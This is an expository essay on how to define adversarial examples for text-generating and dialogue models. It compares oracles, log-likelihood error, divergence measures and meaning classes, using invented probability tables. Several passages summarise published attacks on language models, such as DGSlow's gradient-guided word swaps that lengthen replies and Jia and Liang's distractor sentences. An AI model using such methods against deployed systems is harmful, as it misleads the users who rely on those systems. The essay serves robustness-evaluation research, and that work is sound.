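# Defining adversarial examples for models that write free text

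## What an adversarial example is, and what free text takes away

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning model fails on it. The term comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a neural network labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts that people could hardly see. The network then labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper "ostrich". Researchers have since looked for adversarial examples in translation, summarisation, question answering and dialogue. The image definition took for granted that an output is clearly right or wrong, since a picture either shows an ostrich or does not. Researchers still disagree about what should count as a failure for a dialogue model, which writes free text and can usually give many good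 replies to the same message.

### The definition for image classifiers

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed list. Write O(x) for the correct label. O is the *oracle*, meaning whatever fixes the correct output: a label in a dataset, a known fact, or a person looking at the picture. Starting from an image x that the classifier labels correctly, an altered image x' is an adversarial example if

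‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ O(x').

The double bars stand for the distance between the two images, and ε is a small number that caps it. To measure distance, Szegedy and colleagues squared the pixel changes, added them up and took the square root. For a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute in general, so they used a standard optimiser that balances the size of r against the network's loss, a number that falls as the network gives l more probability. On 64 photographs the average distortion was about 0.0065. The size of the change does not explain the effect by itself, since random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable and the classifier still got about half of them right, while deliberate changes of around 0.06 brought accuracy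 to zero.

The definition is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from a picture of a panda and a small change to it that causes an incorrect output.

The usual definition of an adversarial example relies on a limit on the change to the input, an oracle that gives the correct label, and an error that either occurs or does not. The limit's main use is to make the oracle unnecessary. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from a broader definition with no limit, which covers any input x' that an attacker creates so that the classifier's label f(x') differs from the oracle's label O(x'). This definition is awkward to use because someone has to consult the oracle about every new input. Researchers therefore use a relaxation that allows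 only small changes and assumes that they preserve the correct label, so that O(x') = O(x). They then need only check whether the classifier's label changed.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave one reason for a particular limit on how much an image may be changed. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range, and a classifier should not respond to differences that the camera or file format would discard. When they trained networks on altered images, they gave each one its original's label, and described this as replacing the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

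Even for images, copying the original's label to the altered input is sometimes wrong. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label on 87% of test digits when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier's labels for them matched human labels only 12% of the time. The classifier kept giving the old labels, as guaranteed, after the changes had turned the digits into different ones. Using a better distance doesn't solve the problem in general. If, under some distance, inputs with the same correct label were always closer together than inputs with different labels, one could classify any new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the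 original task.

Human perception is also less stable than the method assumes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that image changes within the range where researchers presumed human judgement to be stable could strongly alter what people reported seeing. Still, the assumption is a good one for most photographs if ε is tiny, and much image research has relied on it.

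### A changed prediction and a wrong one

The relaxation also replaces "the prediction is wrong" with "the prediction changed", and some papers make the changed prediction part of the definition. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to the input that alters the classifier's estimated label, without mentioning which label is correct.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups definitions of an adversarial example by what they compare with f(x'), the classifier's prediction on the altered input. Some use the prediction on the original input, f(x), some use the correct label of the original input, O(x), and some use the correct label of the altered input, O(x'). Only a mismatch with O(x') guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x'. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and the correct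 label is the same for x and x', which is roughly true of imperceptible changes to photographs.

Where those conditions fail, the definitions can give completely different results. In one case from Diochnos and colleagues, a rule outputs "yes" only when certain switches are all on. Say there are ten of them, and a classifier has learned the rule perfectly. It never errs, so it has no adversarial examples under the comparison with O(x'). Yet an attacker who flips switches can always change its prediction, and from a random starting position needs on average 10/2 + 2⁻¹⁰, or about five, flips to do so. The classifier is therefore vulnerable by the "changed" standard. Because of this, Diochnos and colleagues keep the comparison with O(x') as the definition, and treat the others as possible approximations for when nobody knows the correct label of the altered input.

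In language, a small edit can easily change the correct label. Most readers would call the film review "A slow film with just enough charm" narrowly positive. Replacing "just" with "not" makes it negative, so a classifier that switches its label from positive to negative is right both times. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) raises this objection to attacks that count any flipped label as a success. In one of its examples, an automatic attack inserted the words "cram cheesy" into a sentence ranking a film among an actor's best screen work, and the probability of "positive" fell from 1.00 to 0.34. The paper suggests that the meaning may have changed and that the classifier may not be making a mistake. It is hard to say what label a person would give the garbled sentence, and without that label nobody can call the new prediction wrong. Disguised malware is easier to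 judge because it is still malware, so the oracle's answer is known in advance.

### What a language model puts out

A film-review classifier at least returns a label. A language model returns probabilities over text. It works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input x and whatever part of the reply already exists, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole reply y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

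p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

A model's *output distribution* for an input is the probability of each possible reply, and these probabilities add up to 1. A real model has an astronomical number of possible replies, but suppose one has only four, and a user asks it whether to see a new film. The table gives invented probabilities for each reply to the original question, the same question with a typo, and a paraphrase.

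| Reply | "Should I see the new film?" | "Shoud I see the new film?" | "Is the new film worth seeing?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's great." | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "Yes, go and see it." | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| "No, skip it." | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| "What a stupid question." | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the original question, "Yes" has probability 0.80 as the opening word. After "Yes", the continuation "it's great" has probability 0.625 and "go and see it" has probability 0.375. Multiplying each by 0.80 gives the 0.50 and 0.30 in the table.

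The system needs a decoding rule to turn such a distribution into one reply. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different replies. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same reply to the same input. It does not always find the most probable whole reply, because a likely first token can be followed by many continuations that are each unlikely. In the example, greedy decoding gives "Yes, it's great." to the original question, "Yes, go and see it." to the misspelled one and "No, skip it." to the paraphrase.

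The choice of decoding rule matters a good deal in practice. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) trained two dialogue models on Twitter conversations and checked their replies with an automatic detector of offensive language. With beam search, which is related to greedy decoding but keeps several promising partial replies at each step, the detector flagged 0.21% of one model's replies and 0.48% of the other's. With sampling, it flagged 4.06% and 3.60%. The detector makes mistakes (it had classified talk of "killing" a computer process as hate speech), but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The trained models were the same in both runs, so the number of failures counted for a model depends partly on the decoding rule chosen.

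Sampling also makes "the prediction changed" an unreliable test. Two replies sampled from the imaginary model for the same original question will differ about 62% of the time, so a different reply to the altered input doesn't show that the alteration had any effect.

### Open conversation without the three supports

Free text first weakens the limit on the size of the change. Text is made of discrete characters, so an edit can't be kept below a threshold like 1/255, as a change to a pixel can. Henderson and colleagues observed in the 2017 paper that it is almost impossible to alter text without a reader noticing. They instead used changes that readers notice but discount, such as misspellings, which people read past easily, and paraphrases, which keep the meaning. This is a sensible substitute, but a small edit can still change the meaning greatly, as the film review showed. A "small" change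 therefore has to be defined as one that preserves the meaning, and someone has to judge whether it does.

Free text also takes away the oracle, because a message can have more than one good reply. For the question about the film, "Yes, it's great." and "Yes, go and see it." are both good replies. "No, skip it." is probably good too, since people disagree about films. Dialogue datasets record one reply to each message, and a developer can treat that *reference reply* as the expected answer when training a model. But it is only what one person happened to write, so a model that answers differently is not necessarily wrong.

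Without a correct reply, there is no yes-or-no error either. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that defining adversarial examples in a strictly generative setting, with no accuracy or error measure to gauge their effect, was "still an open problem", and that dialogue made it worse because dialogue was already difficult to evaluate. They considered using the log-likelihood error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference reply, and so rises as that reply becomes less probable. But they doubted this measure because it "may not account for similar semantic output distributions". In the table, for example, the typing error cuts the probability of "Yes, it's great." from 0.50 to 0.20, which raises the log-likelihood error, but the model is just as likely to recommend the film because all of the lost probability goes to another way of recommending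 it. Henderson and colleagues tested misspellings and paraphrases on a dialogue model by comparing the meanings of its replies, but left the formal definition to further work.

Meanwhile, people who attacked text generators each picked a measure of success. Henderson and colleagues listed several in their 2018 paper: making the model produce a chosen word, making it omit words, making its new output share no words with the old one, or lowering the output's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, by a set amount. Some of these measures count correct behaviour as failure. One attack they discuss aimed to make an English–German translator output the words "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits"). It succeeded by changing a sentence about a toddler cooking into one about a dog sitting, which the translator translated correctly.

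More recent formal definitions have not filled the gap. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness through the sum of the loss on the original input against its target output Y, the loss on the altered input against a target Y', and a distance between the model's results on the two inputs. For adversarial changes, it sets Y' equal to Y, so both targets are the same sequence of tokens. That works for questions about arithmetic or capital cities. But when a user asks about a film, there is no given Y, and the two loss terms cannot be computed until someone makes one up. Only the distance term could be computed without Y, and it measures how much the results change, not whether the change is an error.

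### Reading comprehension, where answers still have scores

Text as such is not the obstacle. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that read a Wikipedia paragraph and answer a question about it. They used a dataset called SQuAD, in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The answer is known, so a program can score the model's reply by its F1 score, which measures how far the words of the reply overlap with those of the true answer. Jia and Liang wrote an attack as a function A that takes a paragraph p, a question q, the true answer a and the model f and returns an altered example, and defined adversarial accuracy as the average score v over the altered test set D:

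Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f).

They required that the altered example stay close to the original and, more importantly, that a person would still judge the stated answer to be correct. They abandoned both imperceptible changes and paraphrase because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Their main attack adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The attack replaces names, numbers and adjectives in the question, invents a fake answer of the right type, and combines the two into a statement, which crowdworkers then correct and vet. In one example, the paragraph described John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. After the attack added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

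Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang could also check that the original answers were still correct. Among 100 of one model's failures, they found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. When crowdworkers saw paragraphs with one randomly chosen distractor, their score fell only 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2. Because the task has fixed answers, others can repeat the measurement on new models years later. Marcus (2024) did so in *Power in Numbers* with ELECTRA-Small, whose F1 score fell from 83.9% to 29.2%.

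Here the oracle is still available, so we can tell when the model makes an error, even though every added sentence is plainly visible. People who want to narrow the problem to tasks with checkable answers have this kind of result in mind. It doesn't help with the question about the film, because nobody can write an answer key for it.

A definition for open conversation therefore has to say which inputs can be compared. A question and a misspelled version of it can probably be compared, but "Is the new film worth seeing?" and "Should I see the new film?" may not mean quite the same thing. The definition also has to say whether a failure is any change of wording, a shift in the probabilities, a recommendation that turns into a warning, or only the insult that already had a probability of 0.01. Finally, it has to say whether a person, another model or a formula makes these judgments.

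## Why a less likely reference reply is not an error

The simplest way to carry the image definition over to dialogue is to treat one recorded reply as if it were the label. An evaluator takes a reference reply y*, notes how probable the model makes it, alters the input and notes the probability again. If the reply has become less probable, the alteration counts as harmful. The usual measure is the log-likelihood error, which for an input x and a reference reply made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ is

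E(x) = −log p(y* | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

With natural logarithms, the unit of error is the nat. A reply that the model is certain to give has an error of 0, a reply with probability 0.50 has an error of 0.69, and each further halving adds 0.69. Long replies tend to have larger errors merely because their probabilities are products of more terms, so researchers often divide the error E(x) by the number of tokens n. The harm done by an altered input x' is E(x') − E(x).

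### What speaks for the measure

Developers train dialogue models to make this number small. *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (Kannan and Vinyals, 2017) gives the training objective for the model behind Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails. Training maximises the total log probability of the replies that people sent, given the messages they were answering. An alteration that raises the error therefore makes the model worse by the standard its developers chose.

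The measure also needs no judge to read the replies and decide what they mean, and two laboratories with the same model and data will get the same figure. Sampling adds no noise, because the calculation uses the model's probabilities rather than a reply drawn from them. The measure can detect changes too small to alter the most probable reply.

Attackers also like the reference reply's likelihood because, unlike a human judgment that a reply is bad, it can be differentiated. Each factor in the formula is an exact output of the network, so the derivative gives the direction in which to change the input. *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called DGSlow that relies partly on this. DGSlow computes how the reference reply's log-likelihood changes with the numbers that represent each word of the message, combines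 that with a similar calculation for the length of the reply, and replaces the most influential words with close substitutes.

The most developed recent version does without a recorded reference. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take N prompts x₁ to x_N that express the same intent, let the model answer each one, and use every answer as a reference for all the other prompts:

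ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [p(yⱼ | xᵢ) / p(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|.

Here yⱼ is the model's answer to xⱼ and Lⱼ is its length in tokens. The index is 0 if rewording the prompt never changes the probability of any answer. They make a good argument for it. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question has the same accuracy as one that gives a different wrong answer each time, but the second is plainly more sensitive to wording. They present the index as a measure of sensitivity, separate from performance, and not as a count of errors.

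### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a user asks a model "Are you free for dinner on Friday?" and the model has only four possible replies. The reference reply is "Yes, I'm free". Perturbations A and B are two small changes to the question, such as typos, that keep its meaning the same. The probabilities are invented.

| | Original | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I'm free" (reference) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
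| "Sure, Friday works" | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| "No, I'm busy" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| "Sorry, I can't" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Total probability of "yes" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Log-likelihood error in nats | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

Under perturbation A, the error rises from 0.69 to 3.00 nats, but the model is exactly as likely to accept the invitation as before, so the rise is a false alarm. Under perturbation B, the error stays at 0.69 while the probability of accepting falls from 0.70 to 0.52. If a typing error should not affect whether someone is free on Friday, B is the change to worry about, and the measure doesn't detect it. Dividing by length doesn't help. If the reference has five tokens, the error per token rises from 0.14 to 0.60 under A and stays at 0.14 under B. An attacker who searched for the largest rise in error would choose A and discard B.

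The reason is easiest to see if the replies are grouped by what they say. Call a set of replies that say the same thing in the given context a *meaning class*. The probability of the reference is the probability of its class multiplied by the probability of that wording within the class, so the error splits into two parts:

E(x) = −log P(yes | x) − log p("Yes, I'm free" | yes, x).

For the original question, the meaning part of the error is 0.357 and the wording part is 0.336. Under A, the meaning part stays at 0.357 and the wording part rises to 2.639. Under B, the meaning part rises to 0.654 and the wording part falls to 0.039, because nearly all of the model's yes replies are now "Yes, I'm free". These two changes cancel, so the total error stays the same. The error is only the sum of the two parts, and separating them requires deciding which replies belong together.

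The POSIX index has both faults. With greedy decoding, the model answers the original question with "Yes, I'm free" and perturbation A with "Sure, Friday works". If those replies have five and four tokens, the index for the pair of prompts is 0.38. For the original and perturbation B, the greedy reply and its probability are the same, so the index is exactly 0. Chatterjee and colleagues measured eight models on paraphrased open-ended questions and found values between 0.24 and 0.66. A score of 0.38 is within that range, but it could come from a model whose answers never change in meaning. They also found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.66 and the version without chat training 0.25. The index alone doesn't show whether the chat model changes its answers more or only its wording. They acknowledge that answers with the same meaning and different words can have very different probabilities.

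Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described the mechanism for multiple-choice questions. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing, and a correct answer can end up less probable than a wrong one because some of the probability goes to its synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this effect as the total probability of unlisted wordings that mean the same as one of the listed answers. If the listed answers to the dinner question are "Yes, I'm free" and "No, I'm busy", that total is 0.30 for the original and 0.75 under perturbation A. An evaluator who picked the more probable listed answer under A would report that the model declined, because "No, I'm busy" has probability 0.20 and "Yes, I'm free" has 0.05, even though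 the model accepts 70% of the time.

The paper also shows that the unlisted wordings cannot change which listed answer wins if their combined probability is less than the gap between the top two listed answers. Evaluators can meet that condition by pushing a model towards the listed answers, but open conversation has no such list.

### False alarms in recent models

Recent experiments suggest that the false alarms are large in practice. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve wordings of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they scored the open models both by the log-likelihood of the listed options and by having another language model compare the written answer with the correct one. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording,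 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when the language model judged the answers. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Surface form competition may not explain all of that difference, because a model may behave differently when it is scored on probabilities than when it is scored on a written answer. But a result on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, supports this explanation. The automatic scorer for MATH could simplify expressions and recognise equivalent ones, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). Automatic scoring seems to be fine if it can recognise the same answer in another form.

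Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to wording than people had thought, which is probably right on average. This is less reassuring about attacks, because average accuracy can stay level while some answers become wrong and others become right, and an attacker needs only one answer to become wrong. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that correctness was the same under all twelve wordings for 73% of questions overall, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond.

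*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) keeps log-likelihood scoring but tries to correct for its sensitivity to phrasing. Its method, ParaEval, generates several paraphrases of each answer option and scores the option by the most probable one. On four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, standard scoring gave gaps between English and Spanish of 3.0 to 7.3 points on ARC-Challenge, and ParaEval narrowed them. So the sensitivity to phrasing doesn't disappear with scale. The wrong options need paraphrasing too, because paraphrasing only the correct answer inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

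These benchmarks have an answer key, so the paraphrases all have something to be paraphrases of. Dialogue usually doesn't.

### Replies that differ in content

Smart Reply provides a real example similar to the dinner question. Kannan and Vinyals looked at its suggestions for the message "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?" Among one-word replies, the model ranked "Yes", "No" and "yes" highest. The recipient might want to send any of these, although "No" is the opposite answer to the other two, which differ only in capitalization. If "Yes" is the reference, the log-likelihood error increases by the same amount whether a given amount of probability moves from "Yes" to "yes" or to "No".

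A single reference works worse for dialogue than for translation because a source sentence largely determines what a correct translation has to say, so correct translations differ mostly in wording. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) could therefore reason that a changed translation reveals a weakness unless the change to the source justified it. They could also hope to improve the comparison with the reference. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which develops the same work, reports that chrF, a less common overlap score, agreed with human judgement significantly better than the standard BLEU and METEOR.

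Better word matching is of limited help in conversation. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives three sensible replies to an invitation to watch a film: one names a film that is out, one mentions an unfinished assignment, and one asks whether it will rain. The replies have no words in common and mean different things, and nothing in the invitation determines which is right.

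*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of reference-based scores in dialogue. Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support chat for the Ubuntu operating system. Each had five candidate replies: a random one, two chosen by retrieval systems, one from a neural generator and one by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the analysis left out two who agreed poorly with the rest. Liu and colleagues compared the ratings with several automatic scores that measure how close a candidate is to the one recorded reply. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

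| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (shared words and word pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (shared runs of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings on Ubuntu. Removing very common words and punctuation lowered the best Twitter correlation, for BLEU-2, from 0.36 to 0.20, so even that result depended partly on trivial words. The raters agreed well with one another, so the replies did differ in quality, but the scores did not track those differences.

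The study is small, its dialogue systems are a decade old, and it didn't test log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues left out perplexity, the exponential of the error per token, because the model under evaluation would be scoring itself. The evidence against log-likelihood error is therefore indirect. But log-likelihood error, like the scores the study did test, assumes that one recorded reply can represent all the good ones, and the study's results count against that assumption.

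### Adding more references

An obvious fix is to collect several good replies. Log-likelihood error can then use either the most probable reference, as ParaEval does with paraphrases, or the sum of the references' probabilities. Take "Yes, I'm free" and "Sure, Friday works" as references for the dinner question. With the most probable reference, the error starts at 0.69, falls to 0.43 under perturbation A and stays at 0.69 under perturbation B. This removes the false alarm under A but still misses perturbation B. Summing the probabilities works better, because the error stays at 0.36 under A and rises to 0.65 under B, as it should.

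The measure works because someone chose references that all mean yes. "No, I'm busy" and "Sorry, I can't" are also good replies to the question, so a list of good replies should include them. With all four references, the sum is 1.00 in every column and the error is always 0. The evaluator has to choose between a list that covers one meaning, which assumes that the model ought to keep giving that answer, and a list that covers every good reply, which hides a switch from one good reply to another. Either choice requires the human judgment that the measure was supposed to avoid. Real lists are also incomplete, so probability that moves to an acceptable reply missing from the list still looks like an error.

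Attempts to use more references with word-overlap scores have had mixed results. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021), in *On the Use of Linguistic Features*, review one called deltaBLEU, which compares a candidate with human-rated replies from similar conversations and lowers its score if it resembles a bad one. DeltaBLEU's correlation with human judgement was 0.485 over groups of 100 replies, against 0.26 for ordinary BLEU with one reference. For single sentences it was below 0.1, which matters more here because an attack succeeds or fails on a single reply. For another method, people wrote and compared new replies for every context, and a model trained on the results reached 0.514 for single sentences. But both methods need new human-scored replies for each context, which soon becomes impractical.

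Training a model on human ratings to make the comparison doesn't remove the difficulty. ADEM, a neural network that scores a reply from 1 to 5 given the conversation and a reference, had a correlation of 0.436 with human ratings, far higher than that of the overlap scores in the same test. Sai and colleagues then used it to score the reference replies, which people had rated 4 or higher on average. The mean score was 2.75, and it stayed the same when the words of each reply were reversed. Answering every message with "fantastic! how are you?" got a mean score of 3.18.

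### Word overlap and length as signs of success

People who attack text generators often define success by comparing the new output with the old one or with a reference. These criteria are easy to automate, but they count a change in wording as a change in meaning, much as log-likelihood error does.

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked translation and summarisation systems. Their "non-overlapping" attack succeeds if the new output differs from the old one at every word position. They set this strict rule because their method could change the output very easily, and the only difference might be a word such as "the". They still succeeded on 89% of translations and on 84% to 86% of summaries, changing two or three input words on average for the summaries.

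Some of those successes are doubtful. In one, the source sentence described a child splashing in water, and the attack changed it to the garbled "A children is unionists in the water." The German output went from "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water) to a sentence beginning "Kinder sind in der Wasser" (children are in the water). The new German is ungrammatical, but the criterion doesn't test for grammar. The attack counts as a success because "Wasser" moved one place to the right. In another, the original news article mentioned both Slobodan Milosevic ordering his army back to barracks and NATO perhaps not attacking Kosovo, and the attack changed the summary from the first to the second.

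Some serious changes in meaning also count as failed attacks under the non-overlapping rule. Cheng and colleagues themselves point out that replacing "hilft" with "verhaftet" in a German sentence turns a policeman who helps protesters into one who arrests them. They use the example to motivate a different attack, which forces chosen words into the output. Under the non-overlapping rule, this replacement would fail because every other word stays in place. Similarly, in the dinner example, changing "Yes, I'm free" to "Sure, Friday works" passes the test if punctuation is ignored, while changing it to "No, I'm busy" fails because "I'm" is still the second word.

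A fall in BLEU has the same bias. With "Yes, I'm free" as the reference, "No, I'm busy" shares one word in three and "Sure, Friday works" shares none, so the acceptance scores worse than the refusal. Li and colleagues nevertheless use BLEU to judge attacks on dialogue models. They average it with ROUGE-L and METEOR, and count an attack as successful if the altered message stays similar enough to the original and the reply's average score falls by any amount. Even for replies to unaltered messages, BLEU was only about 8 to 18 out of 100.

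With a threshold of zero, a change that moved the score up or down at random would succeed about half the time. Some of the results seem to fit this pattern. On the Blended Skill Talk dataset, the dialogue model DialoGPT scored 14.54 on BLEU and 19.42 on ROUGE-L before any attack. After an older attack, TextBugger, it scored 14.44 and 19.94, so BLEU barely moved and ROUGE-L improved. Even so, 37.5% of TextBugger's attempts counted as successful. METEOR may account for part of this, but ordinary variation between replies would be enough to explain it. DGSlow did lower the scores, to 9.14 and 17.03, with a success rate of 71%, so it likely had some real effect.

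DGSlow also tries to make replies longer by lowering the probability of the token that ends them. Li and colleagues argue that longer replies are usually less relevant and more repetitive, and support this by showing that attacks which lengthen replies also lower the overlap scores. Part of that link comes from how the scores are calculated. BLEU measures the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, so extra words tend to lower it whether or not they make sense. Liu and colleagues found that BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for replies that differed more, while human ratings were nearly the same (2.66 and 2.57).

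In one of DGSlow's examples, a user says that they love salmon and describes how to cook it. DialoGPT's original reply is that it isn't a big fish fan, although it had said earlier that it loved fish. After the attack alters a few words of the user's message, the model says that the dish sounds wonderful, asks about side dishes and mentions asparagus in olive oil. Most people would probably prefer this reply to the original, though the paper presents it as a lengthy, irrelevant output. Another reply in the same conversation, which rambles about parents and feet and ends by asking about internet chat, is clearly bad. A longer reply takes more computation, and someone who pays for the computing may reasonably call that harm, but the extra computation is the same for the asparagus reply and for an equally long one that makes no sense.

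## Failure as a shift in the model's token probabilities

Log-likelihood error measures the probability of one reply and ignores which other replies become more likely when that probability falls. An evaluator can instead compare the model's whole output distributions for the original and altered inputs, and call the model robust if the two are nearly the same. This comparison needs no recorded reply or answer key, because both distributions come from the model. It also covers every reply the model might give, including rare ones that a few samples would probably miss.

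*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) still uses the cruder "changed prediction" test in its definition of an attack. The definition includes generated text among the possible outputs, so even a moved comma in the output would count as a failure. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they measure accuracy on film-review labels and on questions with known answers. A distance between distributions at least separates small changes from large ones.

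### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Write p(y) for the probability of reply y given the original input and q(y) for its probability given the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all replies. In words, it is the average, over replies drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is under p than under q. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If the altered input makes even one possible reply impossible, the divergence is infinite. Swapping p and q generally changes the result.

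The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two probability distributions is the same in either order. It ranges from 0 to about 0.693 in nats, or from 0 to 1 in bits, which use base-2 logarithms.

### Splitting the shift into meaning and wording

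Suppose that every reply belongs to exactly one meaning class, and that the classes are the same for both inputs. Write P(c) and Q(c) for the total probability of class c under p and q. Each reply's probability then splits into a class factor and a wording factor, as the reference reply's did, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [p(y) / q(y)] = log [P(c) / Q(c)] + log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)].

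Averaging both sides over replies drawn from p gives

KL(p‖q) = KL(P‖Q) + Σ P(c) × KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c)).

The first term on the right is the divergence between the meaning distributions, and the second is the average divergence of wording within the classes. Neither can be negative, so the first is never larger than the total. If the total is small, the change in meaning must be small too, however the replies are sorted into classes. This is the best argument for the approach, because the evaluator can limit the change in meaning without knowing the classes or judging what any reply means.

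The guarantee limits how much the probability of any set of replies can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the change is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the probability of accepting an invitation can change by at most 0.10.

A large total proves nothing, because all of it may come from wording. The dinner invitation shows this.

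| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Total KL divergence in nats | 0.916 | 0.320 |
| Meaning part | 0 | 0.067 |
| Wording part | 0.916 | 0.252 |
| JS divergence in bits | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| Probability of "yes" (originally 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Under perturbation A, "Yes, I'm free" contributes 0.50 × log(0.50/0.05) = 1.151 to the total, "Sure, Friday works" contributes 0.20 × log(0.20/0.65) = −0.236, and the two refusals contribute nothing. The total is 0.916 nats (the parts differ slightly because of rounding), and all of it comes from a change in wording. Under perturbation B, the total is only 0.320, but 0.067 of it comes from a real shift towards refusing. Both KL and JS therefore score A, the harmless perturbation, as about three times worse than B.

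The divergence detects B, which log-likelihood error does not, but its total does not separate the meaning part from the rest. By Pinsker's inequality, the total for B implies only that the probability of "yes" changed by at most 0.40. The meaning part alone would lower that limit to 0.183, close to the actual change of 0.18.

The guarantee requires the classes to stay the same for both inputs. If a model answers "Yes" with the same probability to "Are you free on Friday?" and "Are you busy on Friday?", the divergence is 0 even though the answer means the opposite. More generally, a model that ignores its input and always draws from the same list of replies is perfectly stable by this measure. The guarantee is therefore useful only for input changes that don't alter what the possible replies mean, such as most typing errors.

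### Maloyan's stability metric

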